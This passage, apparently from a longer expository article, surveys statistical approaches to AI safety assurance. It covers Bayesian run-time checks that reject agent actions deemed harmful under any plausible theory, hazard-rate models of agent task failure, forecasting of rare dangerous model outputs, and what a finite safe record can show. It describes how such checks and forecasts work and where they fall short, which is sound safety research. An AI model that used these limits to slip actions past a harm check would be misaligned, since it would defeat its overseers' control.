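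One of the paper's authors agreed that the growth is at least this fast, but thought the example unrealistic. If half of the models disagree with the demonstrator's next action, one question nearly doubles the true model's probability, so asking many questions at the start could make that probability large quickly. The probability rises slowly when almost all the models agree at each step and only one is ruled out at a time. Cohen and colleagues concede that they have no general advice for estimating w, and that a real demonstrator may not match any model on the list.

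A uniform finitely additive prior over infinitely many models would make these bounds useless, because it gives every model a weight of zero. Anyone who follows de Finetti in refusing to favour some possibilities over others therefore loses this kind of guarantee.

### Bounding harm at run time

An agent can use the same leading-models rule to check each action before taking it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the rule to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory of the world. If every member thinks an action is safe enough, so does the member who is right.

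Among many theories, at least one will count against almost any action, so only theories that the evidence makes plausible should be considered. Bengio and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior weight w. The proof is a version of Ville's inequality. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability starts at 1/w and does not rise on average, so it has at most a δ chance of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ.

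If α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is among the leading theories at every step. The highest probability of harm under any leading theory is then at least the true probability. With w = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.0005. Suppose that an action is almost harmless under two theories with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.399, but certain to cause harm under a third with probability 0.001. The third theory counts as a leading one, so the check rejects the action, even though the average predicted risk is only about one in a thousand.

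They tested the check on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if the reward is too high, over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps each. With a small α, the check blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like a simpler check that averages over all the theories.

Even a check that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted risks of up to 0.1 per step. If every action has a risk of 0.1, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93. Designers therefore still have to limit the total risk, even when they can reliably estimate the risk of each step.

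Lowering the threshold over time could bound the total risk. If the check rejects any action at step n whose estimated risk exceeds 6d/(π²n²), the theorem and the union bound together limit the total risk to δ + d, which is 2 per cent when δ and d are both 0.01. However, by step 10,000 the check could accept only actions that every leading theory considers almost perfectly safe, so the agent would need something safe to do when the check rejects every other action.

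*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" built around a similar Bayesian approach, which favours simple theories that are consistent with the data. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a check withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm too much compared with staying silent. People also set a maximum for the total increase over the whole run, compared with always staying silent. This limits only the risk that the system adds, so a maximum of 0.1 in log-odds would let a background risk of 1 per cent rise to about 1.1 per cent.

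Bengio and colleagues do not yet know how to calculate the required probabilities efficiently, how to correct for errors in a neural network's estimates of them, or how to keep the check from being far too cautious.

### Measured failure rates

Designers can also try to measure the hazard directly. Under Ord's constant-hazard model, described earlier, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99 per cent of the time should be about 1/70 of the length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks should therefore succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 52 seconds. Each extra nine of reliability divides the length by about ten.

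Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. The people in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would then predict about 6 per cent success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20 per cent. Ord noted that better recovery from mistakes could explain the difference, but so could combining results from people of different ability.

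Later analyses used a Weibull curve, in which the probability of success on a task of length t is e^(−(t/c)^k), where c sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k = 1 and falls during the task if k < 1. In one analysis that Zhao reviews, k was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. These results prompted the change of mind mentioned earlier, which Ord explained in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

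A falling hazard reduces reliability on short tasks. With k = 0.7, the agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks reaches a 99 per cent success rate only on tasks of about 8.5 seconds or less.

Zhao's argument that such curves cannot show how the hazard changes within a task applies here too. Zhao's own test uses repeated runs, but runs launched together may share infrastructure problems and so fail together, which would make the hazard seem to rise. Zhao therefore also compared runs from different batches. In the earlier release of METR's data, this comparison still gave evidence against a constant or falling hazard for all five frontier models. In the later release, it gave such evidence for three of the five models with enough data.

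All these figures describe failures to complete a task. Most such failures are harmless because someone can run the task again, so the figures do not measure the rate of irreversible mistakes.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A harmful behaviour may be too rare to appear in testing but still likely to occur among billions of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate its frequency before it has appeared. They measure the probability, which can be far below one in a million, that the model's answer to each test query shows the behaviour. They then predict the highest such probability in a much larger set of queries.

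Let Q(n) be the value such that only one query in n has a probability of Q(n) or higher of triggering the behaviour. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(n) tends to fall by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose it is 20 for n = 100 and 14 for n = 1,000, a factor of 0.7. It should then be 9.8 for n = 10,000 and about 6.9 for n = 100,000. The rate at which the behaviour occurs would rise from less than once in a million answers for the worst query in 1,000 to about once in 1,000 answers for the worst query in 100,000.

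The method fits this pattern to the ten riskiest test queries. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 per cent were that close. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, while those of a simpler statistical model were too low 72 per cent of the time.

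They also estimate the probability that at least one answer in a deployment shows the behaviour:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

where pᵢ is the probability for query i. This is one minus the survival probability, with queries in place of steps. It can be high even when no single query is very risky. When they used 1,000 test queries, the forecasts of this total were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

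*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses similar statistics to predict the chance that the worst query in a new set exceeds a given level of risk. It tests the method on 7,725 queries, with 30 per cent used for evaluation and 70 per cent for deployment.

Forecasts like these work for deployments of a stated size. Jones and colleagues tested deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, with both sets of queries drawn from the same source. If people start asking different questions, the forecast may fail. If the questions and the model stay the same forever and the average risk is above zero, the behaviour is certain to appear eventually. The forecast can help developers decide when to stop or fix the model, but it cannot make an endless deployment safe.

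### What a finite record can show

Suppose that an agent has completed a million steps without the event. If the hazard is constant and above about three in a million per step, the chance of such a record was less than 5 per cent. The record therefore rules out higher hazards at the usual 95 per cent level. But a hazard of three in a million would still make the event 95 per cent likely within the next million steps, so a safe record alone gives little assurance about a future run of the same length.

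Some writers conclude that precise probabilities for unprecedented catastrophes mostly reflect the assumptions behind them. If two theories predict the record equally well, the record leaves their relative odds unchanged, even if one implies that disaster is likely and the other that it is not. A prior that favours simple theories does not settle those odds, because simplicity depends on the language used to state the theories. If translating between two languages takes up to 20 bits in each direction, the prior odds between two theories can differ from one language to the other by a factor of up to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

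Critics reply that an event can be unprecedented and still predictable. People whose planet has never been hit by a large meteor can use physics to predict what an approaching one will do. Theories about AI also rest on assumptions about algorithms, economics and politics, which people can test without waiting for a catastrophe. The sceptics accept the meteor example, since nobody disputes how meteors work, but say that people who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism itself.

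The critics are right that a lack of precedent does not by itself make a risk unknowable. The sceptical argument applies only if the rival theories make the same predictions about everything people can observe before the event, and its defenders would have to show this in each case. The defenders also suggest looking for warning signs whose meaning both sides agree on in advance. The measurements by Jones and colleagues can serve as such signs. The probability that a model will produce a dangerous answer can rise from one in a billion to one in a thousand before anyone sees such an answer, and people who disagree about the eventual danger can still agree that the risk has grown.
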